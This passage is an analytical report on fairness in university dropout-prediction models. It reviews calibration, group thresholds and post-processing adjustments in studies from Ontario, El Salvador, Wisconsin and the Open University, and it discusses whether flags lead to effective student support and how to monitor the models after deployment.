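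The calibrated scores may have been too high. If scores are right on average, a group's dropout rate equals its generalised false-alarm rate divided by the sum of its generalised false-alarm and missed-dropout rates. For all test students, the uncalibrated rates (0.19 false alarm and 0.73 missed) imply a dropout rate of 21%, and the calibrated rates (0.42 and 0.36) imply 54%. The rate in the whole dataset was 43%. The later intakes seem unlikely to have had a higher rate, because a newer study plan had a lower rate than the old one.

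After calibration, the AUC for students with higher grades rose from 0.52 to 0.71. A correction that keeps students in the same order cannot change AUC, so the calibrated model must have ranked them differently, perhaps because the software retrained the network. Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues do not name their software, but the default method in scikit-learn trains several copies of a model on different parts of the data, calibrates each and averages the results. With roughly 130 test students in each half, an AUC has a margin of error of about 10 points. Only the 17-point gap by admission grade is hard to explain by chance, and the calibrated model does not have that gap.

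The researchers then tried to equalise the generalised false-alarm rates with Pleiss and colleagues' group-averaging method, which did worst of the four remedies on OULAD. They report that the ratios between groups moved close to 1 in most cases. But after the adjustment, the calibrated model's AUC for students with higher grades was exactly 0.50, and their two generalised rates, 0.57 and 0.43, add up to 1. Both results would follow if all these students received the same score, 0.43. The same happened to students born and resident in the country, who made up 88% of the students and all received a score of 0.54, so the university could no longer have ranked students within either group.

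### Six adjustments at an Ontario college

McConvey and colleagues conducted by far the largest of the studies that adjust scores after training, using 168,550 student records from an Ontario college. They changed only the outputs of their replica of the college's bought-in system. They counted students as successful if they finished their programme within the allowed time, so transferring to another institution counted as failure.

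The college treats domestic and international students as separate populations, so the researchers trained a model for each group on half of the records, after adding synthetic students to balance the outcomes. They fitted an isotonic correction to each model on a quarter of the records and tested on the remaining 42,138. Their tables count predicted success as the positive result, and the rates below reverse that coding.

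| Group | Missed, before | Missed, after | False alarm, before | False alarm, after | Flagged, before | Flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 32.1% | 40.6% | 12.4% | 6.9% | 29.4% | 23.0% |
| Women | 47.6% | 56.1% | 6.9% | 3.4% | 16.8% | 12.2% |
| Domestic | 37.4% | 43.8% | 12.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 24.4% |
| International | 41.3% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 14.4% | 8.4% |
| Under 25 | 33.9% | 43.0% | 11.7% | 6.2% | 27.9% | 21.3% |
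| Over 35 | 61.9% | 66.8% | 5.5% | 3.4% | 11.4% | 8.8% |

Calibration cut the gender gap in false alarms from 5.5 to 3.5 points but left the gender gap in missed students at 15.5. The gap in missed students matters most for who gets help, and between domestic and international students it more than tripled, from 3.9 to 12.5 points, although McConvey and colleagues say it widened "slightly".

Much of the increase probably comes from flagging fewer students. Balancing the training data had raised the risk scores, and calibration lowered them again, so at the same threshold the number of flagged students fell by 24%, from about 9,800 to 7,400. The published rates imply that 34% of domestic students and 16% of international students did not complete. Because fewer international students have a risk above 50%, a threshold near that level misses more of those who do not complete. The isotonic corrections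 could hardly have made the model worse at ranking students within either population, and overall AUC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.863. A fairer comparison would lower the threshold after calibration until it flagged as many students as before, but the researchers did not report one.

They then applied six published adjustments to the calibrated scores. These are the results by residency:

| Adjustment | Missed, domestic | Missed, international | Flagged, domestic | Flagged, international |
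|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | 43.8% | 56.3% | 24.4% | 8.4% |
| One threshold tuned for fairness and accuracy (GetFair) | 49.9% | 56.4% | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| Another correction curve per group (decoupled classifiers) | 43.8% | 56.3% | 24.4% | 8.4% |
| Changing borderline predictions by group (reject option) | 38.4% | 58.2% | 28.7% | 7.9% |
| Reversing predictions with a high "bias score" (MBS) | 43.8% | 55.1% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
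| Replacing predictions with a second model's (bias mitigation) | 43.8% | 77.3% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Group thresholds for equal shares flagged (GBCP) | 16.4% | 8.7% | 53.0% | 56.4% |

The decoupled classifiers in effect apply Platt scaling to each group's scores, which already had an isotonic correction. Fitting them by residency or gender changed no predictions, and fitting them by age changed only 23. The remaining gaps by gender and age therefore don't seem to come from miscalibrated scores near the threshold, so recalibrating again would not remove them.

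The reject option and bias mitigation gave worse results for international students because both, as implemented, treated the smallest group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for them more often. Both methods also treat a prediction of success as the favourable result, so they favoured international students by taking them off the list of students predicted to drop out. Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the published rates imply that about 580 of those students did not complete. Repeating the procedure with 20 random seeds gave the same result every time.

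McConvey and colleagues reran both methods with the disadvantaged group defined as the one with the lowest rate of predicted success, which was domestic students. Bias mitigation then changed nothing. The reject option missed 49.9% of domestic and 46.2% of international non-completers. International non-completers had been missed more often by 12.5 points, and now domestic ones were by 3.7 points, while the list of flagged students was only about 4% shorter. The researchers stress that more struggling domestic students went unflagged. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether a flag is mainly a burden or mainly an offer of help. Domestic students were worse off to begin with in the first case, and international students in the second.

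The method that reverses predictions nearly closed the gender gap in false alarms, cutting them to 0.2% for women and 0.5% for men, but it missed 83.7% of female and 73.4% of male non-completers. The researchers call such results "fairness theatre" because the figures on a dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

The study has no results for deprivation, prior education or earlier attempts. The college had records of whether students were the first in their family to attend college for only 47% of them, too few to analyse. The replica may also differ from the real system, so the rates are only rough estimates.

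### A separate threshold for each group

Recalibrating by group and then using one threshold has the same effect as using different thresholds on the original scores. In the example with understated scores, flagging everyone with a recalibrated score above 0.6 means flagging the more deprived students at original scores above 0.5 and the less deprived students at original scores above 0.7. This is easy to defend because students with the same real risk get the same treatment. If the thresholds differ after the scores have been corrected, a student in one group is flagged while a student in the other with the same or a higher risk is not.

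The usual aim is to equalise detection rates while keeping the list at a fixed length. A group's detection rate can only rise as its threshold falls, so there is one way to divide a given number of places that makes the rates equal. With correct scores of 0.2 and 0.7 and lots drawn among students with the same score, the cost depends on how many places there are:

| | 300 places, one threshold | 300 places, equal detection | 1,200 places, one threshold | 1,200 places, equal detection |
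|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less deprived students flagged | 100 | 120 | 400 | 540 |
| More deprived students flagged | 200 | 180 | 800 | 660 |
| Detection rate, less deprived | 17.5% | 21% | 70% | 77% |
| Detection rate, more deprived | 23.3% | 21% | 93.3% | 77% |
| Non-completers reached | 210 | 210 | 840 | 770 |

With 300 places, equal detection does not change the number of non-completers reached, because the students who swap places all have a 70% risk. With 1,200 places, the university has to flag 140 less deprived students with a 20% risk in place of 140 more deprived students with a 70% risk, and it reaches 70 fewer non-completers. Flags also become unequally reliable, since 70% of flagged students in the more deprived group do not complete, compared with 57% in the less deprived group. Using one shared threshold does not generally solve this. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*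 (2018) proves that no useful common threshold is guaranteed to make flags equally reliable, even when scores are calibrated within each group.

In both cases, equalising detection rates leaves the more deprived group with fewer places. This will be common in dropout prediction, because the group with more dropouts usually has the higher detection rate. Separate thresholds help a disadvantaged group only where the model misses a larger share of its non-completers than of other groups', as it did for rural minority students in Vietnam.

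Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, used real data from four cases to measure how much accuracy is lost by making predictions fairer. One case was school dropout in El Salvador, where the education ministry wanted to identify the 10,000 pupils most at risk in the state of San Salvador. They compared pupils who were much older than their classmates with the rest. Many over-age pupils have presumably repeated a year, so this is the nearest evidence on students with earlier attempts. Before any adjustment, the disparity in detection rates between the two groups was as large as 250%.

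The researchers trained models on one cohort, chose thresholds that equalised detection across groups on the next, and tested them on a third. The disparities shrank substantially, and in all four cases the share of listed people who had the outcome changed by no more than 1 percentage point. Using the best model for each group did no better than adjusting one good model. The result for El Salvador rests on only a few cohorts, one of which had little disparity to begin with, but it fits the example, in which equalising detection makes short lists only slightly less accurate.

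The same technique can equalise a different error if the outcome coding is reversed. *Evaluation of Fairness Trade-offs in Predicting Student Success*, a 2020 study of an American university, used thresholds of 0.46 and 0.59 for two ethnic groups and 0.48 and 0.58 for men and women, without fixing the number of places. "Positive" meant predicted success, so the thresholds equalised false alarms, and detection rates for struggling students could still differ. The adjustment narrowed the gap in the share predicted to succeed but widened the gap in how often those predictions were right. The thresholds were chosen and tested on the same students, so the gaps would probably close less fully on a new intake.

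They also report the objection that separate thresholds may be unfair. McConvey and colleagues similarly note that two students with identical risk scores can get different support because of their group. The objection is strong if the scores are equally accurate for both groups, but much weaker if a score of 0.5 means a 70% risk in one group.

A university could lower the threshold only for the worse-served group so that nobody loses a place, but staff capacity limits how far this can go. In the example with 1,200 places, raising the less deprived group's detection rate from 70% to 93.3% would mean flagging another 467 students, of whom only 93 would not complete. The list would be 39% longer. In Ontario, setting group thresholds to equalise the share flagged gave the lowest missed-student rates in the table above, but it flagged more than half of all students. McConvey and colleagues estimate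 that this would mean about 100 students per adviser in the first weeks of term at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, too many for the list to show whom to contact first.

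## Judging whether a remaining gap affects who gets help

Reweighting, recalibration and separate thresholds usually leave some gap between groups. Whether that gap harms students depends on how many support places there are, who reads the model's list of students, whether they contact the students on it, and whether the contact helps.

The running example has 400 non-completers among 1,000 less deprived students and 600 among 1,000 more deprived students. With correct scores and 300 places, the list includes 70 less deprived and 140 more deprived non-completers. Suppose staff reach 60% of the listed students in the less deprived group but only 40% in the more deprived group, and that contact persuades one in five would-be leavers to stay. The lower contact rate might arise because more of the phone numbers are out of date.

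| Non-completers | Less deprived | More deprived |
|---|---|---|
| Would leave without help | 400 | 600 |
| On the list | 70 (17.5%) | 140 (23.3%) |
| Reached by staff | 42 (10.5%) | 56 (9.3%) |
| Stay because of the contact | 8 (2.1%) | 11 (1.9%) |

More deprived non-completers are 6 percentage points more likely to be on the list but 1 point less likely to be contacted. An audit of the scores alone would find only the first difference. The amount of help is also very small compared with the need. Completion rises by about 1 point in each group, so the 20-point completion gap between them barely changes.

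### How many places there are

Fixing the model may do less for the worse-served group than hiring another adviser. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compared the two options with a mathematical model and with records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. If staff can see a share α of people, and a share β are in greatest need, the share of the neediest who get a place is

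V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a point on the standard bell curve. Φ₂ is the probability that two bell-curve variables with correlation ρ both fall below their points, and ρ² is the share of the variation in need that the predictions explain. Suppose 20% of students are in greatest need, staff can see 20% of all students, and the predictions explain 25% of the variation. By the formula, staff would see 44% of the students in greatest need. Seeing 25% of all students instead would raise this to 51%, while predictions that explained 30% of the variation would raise it only to 46%. Adding places is therefore the better use of money unless it costs more than about two and a half times as much as improving the predictions.

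Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that further improvements in prediction are most valuable when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation. Dropout models fall between these extremes. The jobseeker data were consistent with the theory, but the study included no students, and need in their formula varies by degree, while dropout is a yes-or-no outcome.

Who gets help also depends on how a university allocates its support places. *Fairness Audits of Institutional Risk Models in Deployed ML Pipelines*, published in April 2026, examines the early warning system at Centennial College in Ontario. The auditors rebuilt the model from the college's design documents and training data, which contained 102,353 records from 2011 to 2019, and tested it on 15,461 students. The college scores domestic and international students with separate models, then sorts them into tiers of fixed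 size: the bottom 23% are high risk, the next 27% medium and the top half low.

The audit treats success as the positive class, so its "false positives" are missed students. In the terms used so far, the models' results before sorting were:

| | Domestic women | Domestic men | International women | International men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 73% | 59% | 89% | 82% |
| Missed-student rate | 32% | 23% | 26% | 18% |
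| False-alarm rate | 10% | 17% | 5% | 8% |

The gaps by age were larger. The models missed 61% of domestic non-completers aged 36–40, compared with 20% of those aged 19–20.

Sorting students into risk tiers put 74% of the men who did not complete in the high-risk tier, compared with 63% of the women. The auditors conclude that the tiers amplify the model's disparities. That seems overstated for gender, because the models' detection rates for men and women already differed by 8 or 9 points, and the tiers add only a point or two. For residency, the auditors compare a ratio of high-risk labels with a ratio of accuracy, which measure different things.

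The auditors' objection to the medium tier is stronger, because students with risks from about 20% to about 60% all get the same level of help. The tier's higher mean squared error, 0.18 against 0.04 in the low-risk tier, does not show poor calibration, although the auditors cite it as a sign of this. Even perfectly calibrated scores of 40% would have an error of 0.24.

The auditors had no records of who received help, so their evidence covers only the list. They found that both models relied heavily on programme details such as length and credential type, and they ask whether the college needs predictions about individuals at all.

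### Whether the list needs to name individuals

The best-known evidence on whether a remaining gap affects who gets help comes from Wisconsin's public schools. The state's Dropout Early Warning System scored middle-school pupils from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The scores sorted pupils well, as nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high risk.

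To find out whether the label helped, the researchers compared pupils who scored just above or just below the cut-off for high risk and were nearly identical except for the label. Those labelled high risk were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, with an interval from −2 to 12 points, so the label may have had no effect.

The scores also ranked some groups behind others with the same risk. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils scored about 0.35 and non-White pupils about 0.6. Lower scores meant higher priority, so a school working down the list would reach the White pupils first. Pupils who did not qualify for free or reduced-price lunch also came ahead of equally at-risk pupils who did. However, scores of 0.35 and 0.6 were both labelled high-risk, so at this level of risk the gap would matter only in schools that ran out of places partway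 through the high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues could not tell whether the gap had widened inequalities in graduation.

They then tested a simpler way to choose pupils, using only facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and community make-up. Adding facts about individual pupils improved the predictions only slightly. Wisconsin is highly segregated, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Within a school, test scores, race and gender were only weakly related to graduating. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that warnings about whole schools or districts would also be much more useful for improving graduation rates.

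The argument holds only if help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. In that case, a list of pupils to help only has to leave out those who are nearly certain to graduate, and choosing by district does that about as reliably as choosing by individual score. If help works mainly for pupils on the verge of leaving, choosing by individual score works better.

The researchers warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, and later evidence supports that caution. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), a study of how to allocate help in St. Louis that did not concern students, found that targeting individuals had significant value even in that highly segregated city.

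The Open University looks even less like Wisconsin. Its students are spread across the country, and home-area deprivation is only weakly related to results in the one OULAD course with published figures. In the simulation study by da Silva and colleagues, models without weekly activity data had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.66 for withdrawal by week 18, while a model with these data reached 0.77. A list of deprived postcodes would therefore be a poor substitute for individual scores at the Open University.

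### Whether staff act, and whether contact helps

A flag affects who gets help only if a tutor acts on it. *Learning Analytics as a Weapon in the Fight Against Awarding Gaps* (Bayer, 2023) reports that more than a third of Open University educators were using the prediction system by late 2023. If only a third of tutors act on the flags, and those tutors are spread evenly across student groups, a 10-point gap in detection becomes a gap of about 3 points in contact. If tutors in some regions or on some courses use the system more than others, that difference could easily affect who is contacted more than the model's gap does.

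Evidence that contacting students improves retention is mixed. *How Can Predictive Learning Analytics and Motivational Interventions Increase Student Retention* (Herodotou, Naydenova and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial at the Open University in which retention was better among the 318 students who received motivational contact than among the 312 in the control group.

In trials at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam universities, every at-risk student got an email about the available support, and a random half were also due a phone call from an adviser. Neither university found a measurable difference in engagement, according to *New report using learning analytics to prompt student support interventions* by TASO, a British centre that studies what works in widening access to higher education. Adding a call to an email may achieve little, but some contact could still be better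 than none.

Automated messages have a weaker record. Wonkhe's *Nudge emails don't work but humans do* reports on three trials in which universities used engagement data to find students with apparent wellbeing problems and sent them emails or app notifications. The messages did not work, though the trials targeted wellbeing, not dropout.

Ho, Carson and colleagues (2026), in *Post-trial review report*, describe a trial with second- and third-year business students at Curtin University in Australia. Staff identified 901 of 1,800 students as at risk and assigned them to a control group or to one of three levels of support. The pass rate was 89% in the control group and 90%, 90% and 91% in the support groups, and the differences were not significant. With about 225 students per group, the trial could reliably detect only a gain of about 8 points or more, which would have meant a pass rate of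 97%. Risk was also defined so loosely that half of all students were identified, and 89% of those in the control group passed without the added support.

### The Open University's awarding gap

Only one of these evaluations reports whether using predictions narrowed a gap for students from deprived areas. The Open University ran a pilot with over 1,500 students on three science and technology courses that began in October 2019. Nineteen tutors received predictions of which students were likely to miss an assignment or score poorly. The university asked them to contact those students before each of the first three assignments and let them decide whether to use the predictions after that. Researchers compared these tutors' students with students whose tutors did not use the system.

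| Pass rate | Tutor used predictions | Tutor did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 64% | 61% | 3 points |
| Most deprived areas | 58% | 54% | 4 points |
| Black, Asian and minority ethnic students | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

Students whose tutors used the predictions were 7% more likely to pass, after controlling for other influences on success. In *Understanding the BAME awarding gap at The Open University*, Fernandez, Hlosta and colleagues (2022) describe the benefit as significantly higher for students from more deprived areas. The benefit for minority ethnic students was not statistically significant, which they attribute to small numbers.

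The deprivation gap in raw pass rates seems to have narrowed only slightly. Students from the most deprived areas were 7 points below the average where tutors did not use predictions and 6 points below it where they did. Even this small narrowing is uncertain. If each of the 19 tutors had about 20 students, and a quarter of those came from the most deprived areas, the 58% would be based on about 95 people. The margin of error on the 4-point difference would then be more than 10 points either way. Statistical controls can reduce that uncertainty, but the results of students who share a tutor are not independent, which increases it.

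The larger problem is that the university did not assign tutors at random. Fernandez and colleagues controlled for tutors' experience and their previous students' pass rates, but more attentive tutors may still have been more likely to take part, as in the earlier dashboard evaluations. The design also cannot separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of telling tutors to contact students, so tutors asked to call everyone who seemed quiet might have done as well without a model.

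The report gives another reason why predicting submission fairly may not be enough. On introductory science and technology courses, Black students scored 11 points below White students on the first assignment, and the gap in coursework marks had grown to 18 points before the exam. A model that predicts submission could be equally accurate for both groups and still never flag a student who submits every assignment but gets low marks. Tutors in the pilot could also see predictions of low marks, but some faculties have switched that feature off because of concern that it might influence grading.

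Six Black students and six educators discussed the findings in focus groups and interviews. The educators thought that students who had been overlooked in earlier schooling might lack the confidence to ask for help, so a prompt to the tutor could matter more for them. That would explain a larger benefit for deprived students, but the pilot did not test this explanation.

### What a simulation cannot show

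Some researchers simulate support when they have no records of who received it. da Silva and colleagues took their OULAD withdrawal model and added a rule that flags any student with no site activity for a week. They assumed that support reduces a flagged student's weekly risk of withdrawing for two weeks. With an assumed reduction of 8%, 106 more of the 9,778 students in the test set, or about 1.1%, remain at week 18. The gain is 2.7% with a 20% reduction and 8.7% with a 60% reduction. The researchers chose the assumed reductions themselves, and they say the results are not estimates of what support would achieve.

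The simulated support changed the gap in retention between men and women, and between disabled and other students, by about 0.0005, or 5 students in 10,000. The intervals around these changes exclude zero, but that is not evidence that support narrows gaps, because the intervals reflect only the resampling of students, with the assumed benefit held fixed. The simulation also assumes the same proportional benefit for every flagged student, so the gap can change only because groups differ in their starting risk and in how often the rule flags them. For example, an 8% cut lowers a 60% risk by 4.8 points and a 40% risk by 3.2 points, so the gap between two such groups would narrow even though the proportional benefit is the same.

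The simulation therefore cannot show whether tutors call some students less often, whether some students are less likely to answer, or whether a call helps a student with a late loan as much as one who has lost interest. A university can use it to work out how many students a rule would flag before adopting the rule.

### Monitoring after deployment

A university should recompute each group's detection rate and false-alarm rate after every presentation, at the point where the places ran out. While there is still time to help, staff can compare the share of each group flagged and the share contacted. Repeated checks will turn up some gaps by chance, so a gap that persists across several presentations deserves more attention than one that appears once.

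The records must cover the whole chain from score to outcome:

- the score on the day staff saw it, and the threshold in force
- whether anyone opened the list
- each attempt at contact, its date and whether the student responded
- the final result, including the date of any withdrawal

At Curtin, Ho and colleagues could not track withdrawals reliably or tell which support had influenced a student's decision. Massey University logs its contacts with students, and Susnjak and colleagues report that these rose from 212 in 2022 to 1,486 in 2024. With seven times as many contacts, a gap in the same model could have very different consequences two years later.

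Successful help also changes the outcomes used to judge the model. Suppose 100 students in each of two groups would drop out if they got no help, and the model flags 70 of them in each group. Staff contact all 70 in the first group and nobody in the second, and one in five of those contacted stays. The first group now has 86 dropouts, of whom the model flagged 56, a detection rate of 65%. The second group's rate is still 70%. An audit would show a detection rate 5 points lower in the group that got help, and would count the 14 students who stayed as false alarms.

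Fernandez and colleagues suggest that help from tutors could be one reason the Open University model has a higher false-alarm rate for Black students. If a university retrains its model on outcomes that this help improved, the model will predict a lower risk for these students, and the next intake may not get the same help.

One solution is to draw lots among students with similar scores at the point where places run out. Nobody then loses a place to a student in less need, and those who miss out serve as a comparison group. If contact cut non-completion from 70% to 56%, about 180 students in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. To find out whether contact works equally well for repeat students or students from deprived areas, a university would need about that many from each group, which may take several presentations. If lots are unacceptable, the university can compare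 students just above and just below the threshold, as the Wisconsin researchers did, though this needs far more students.
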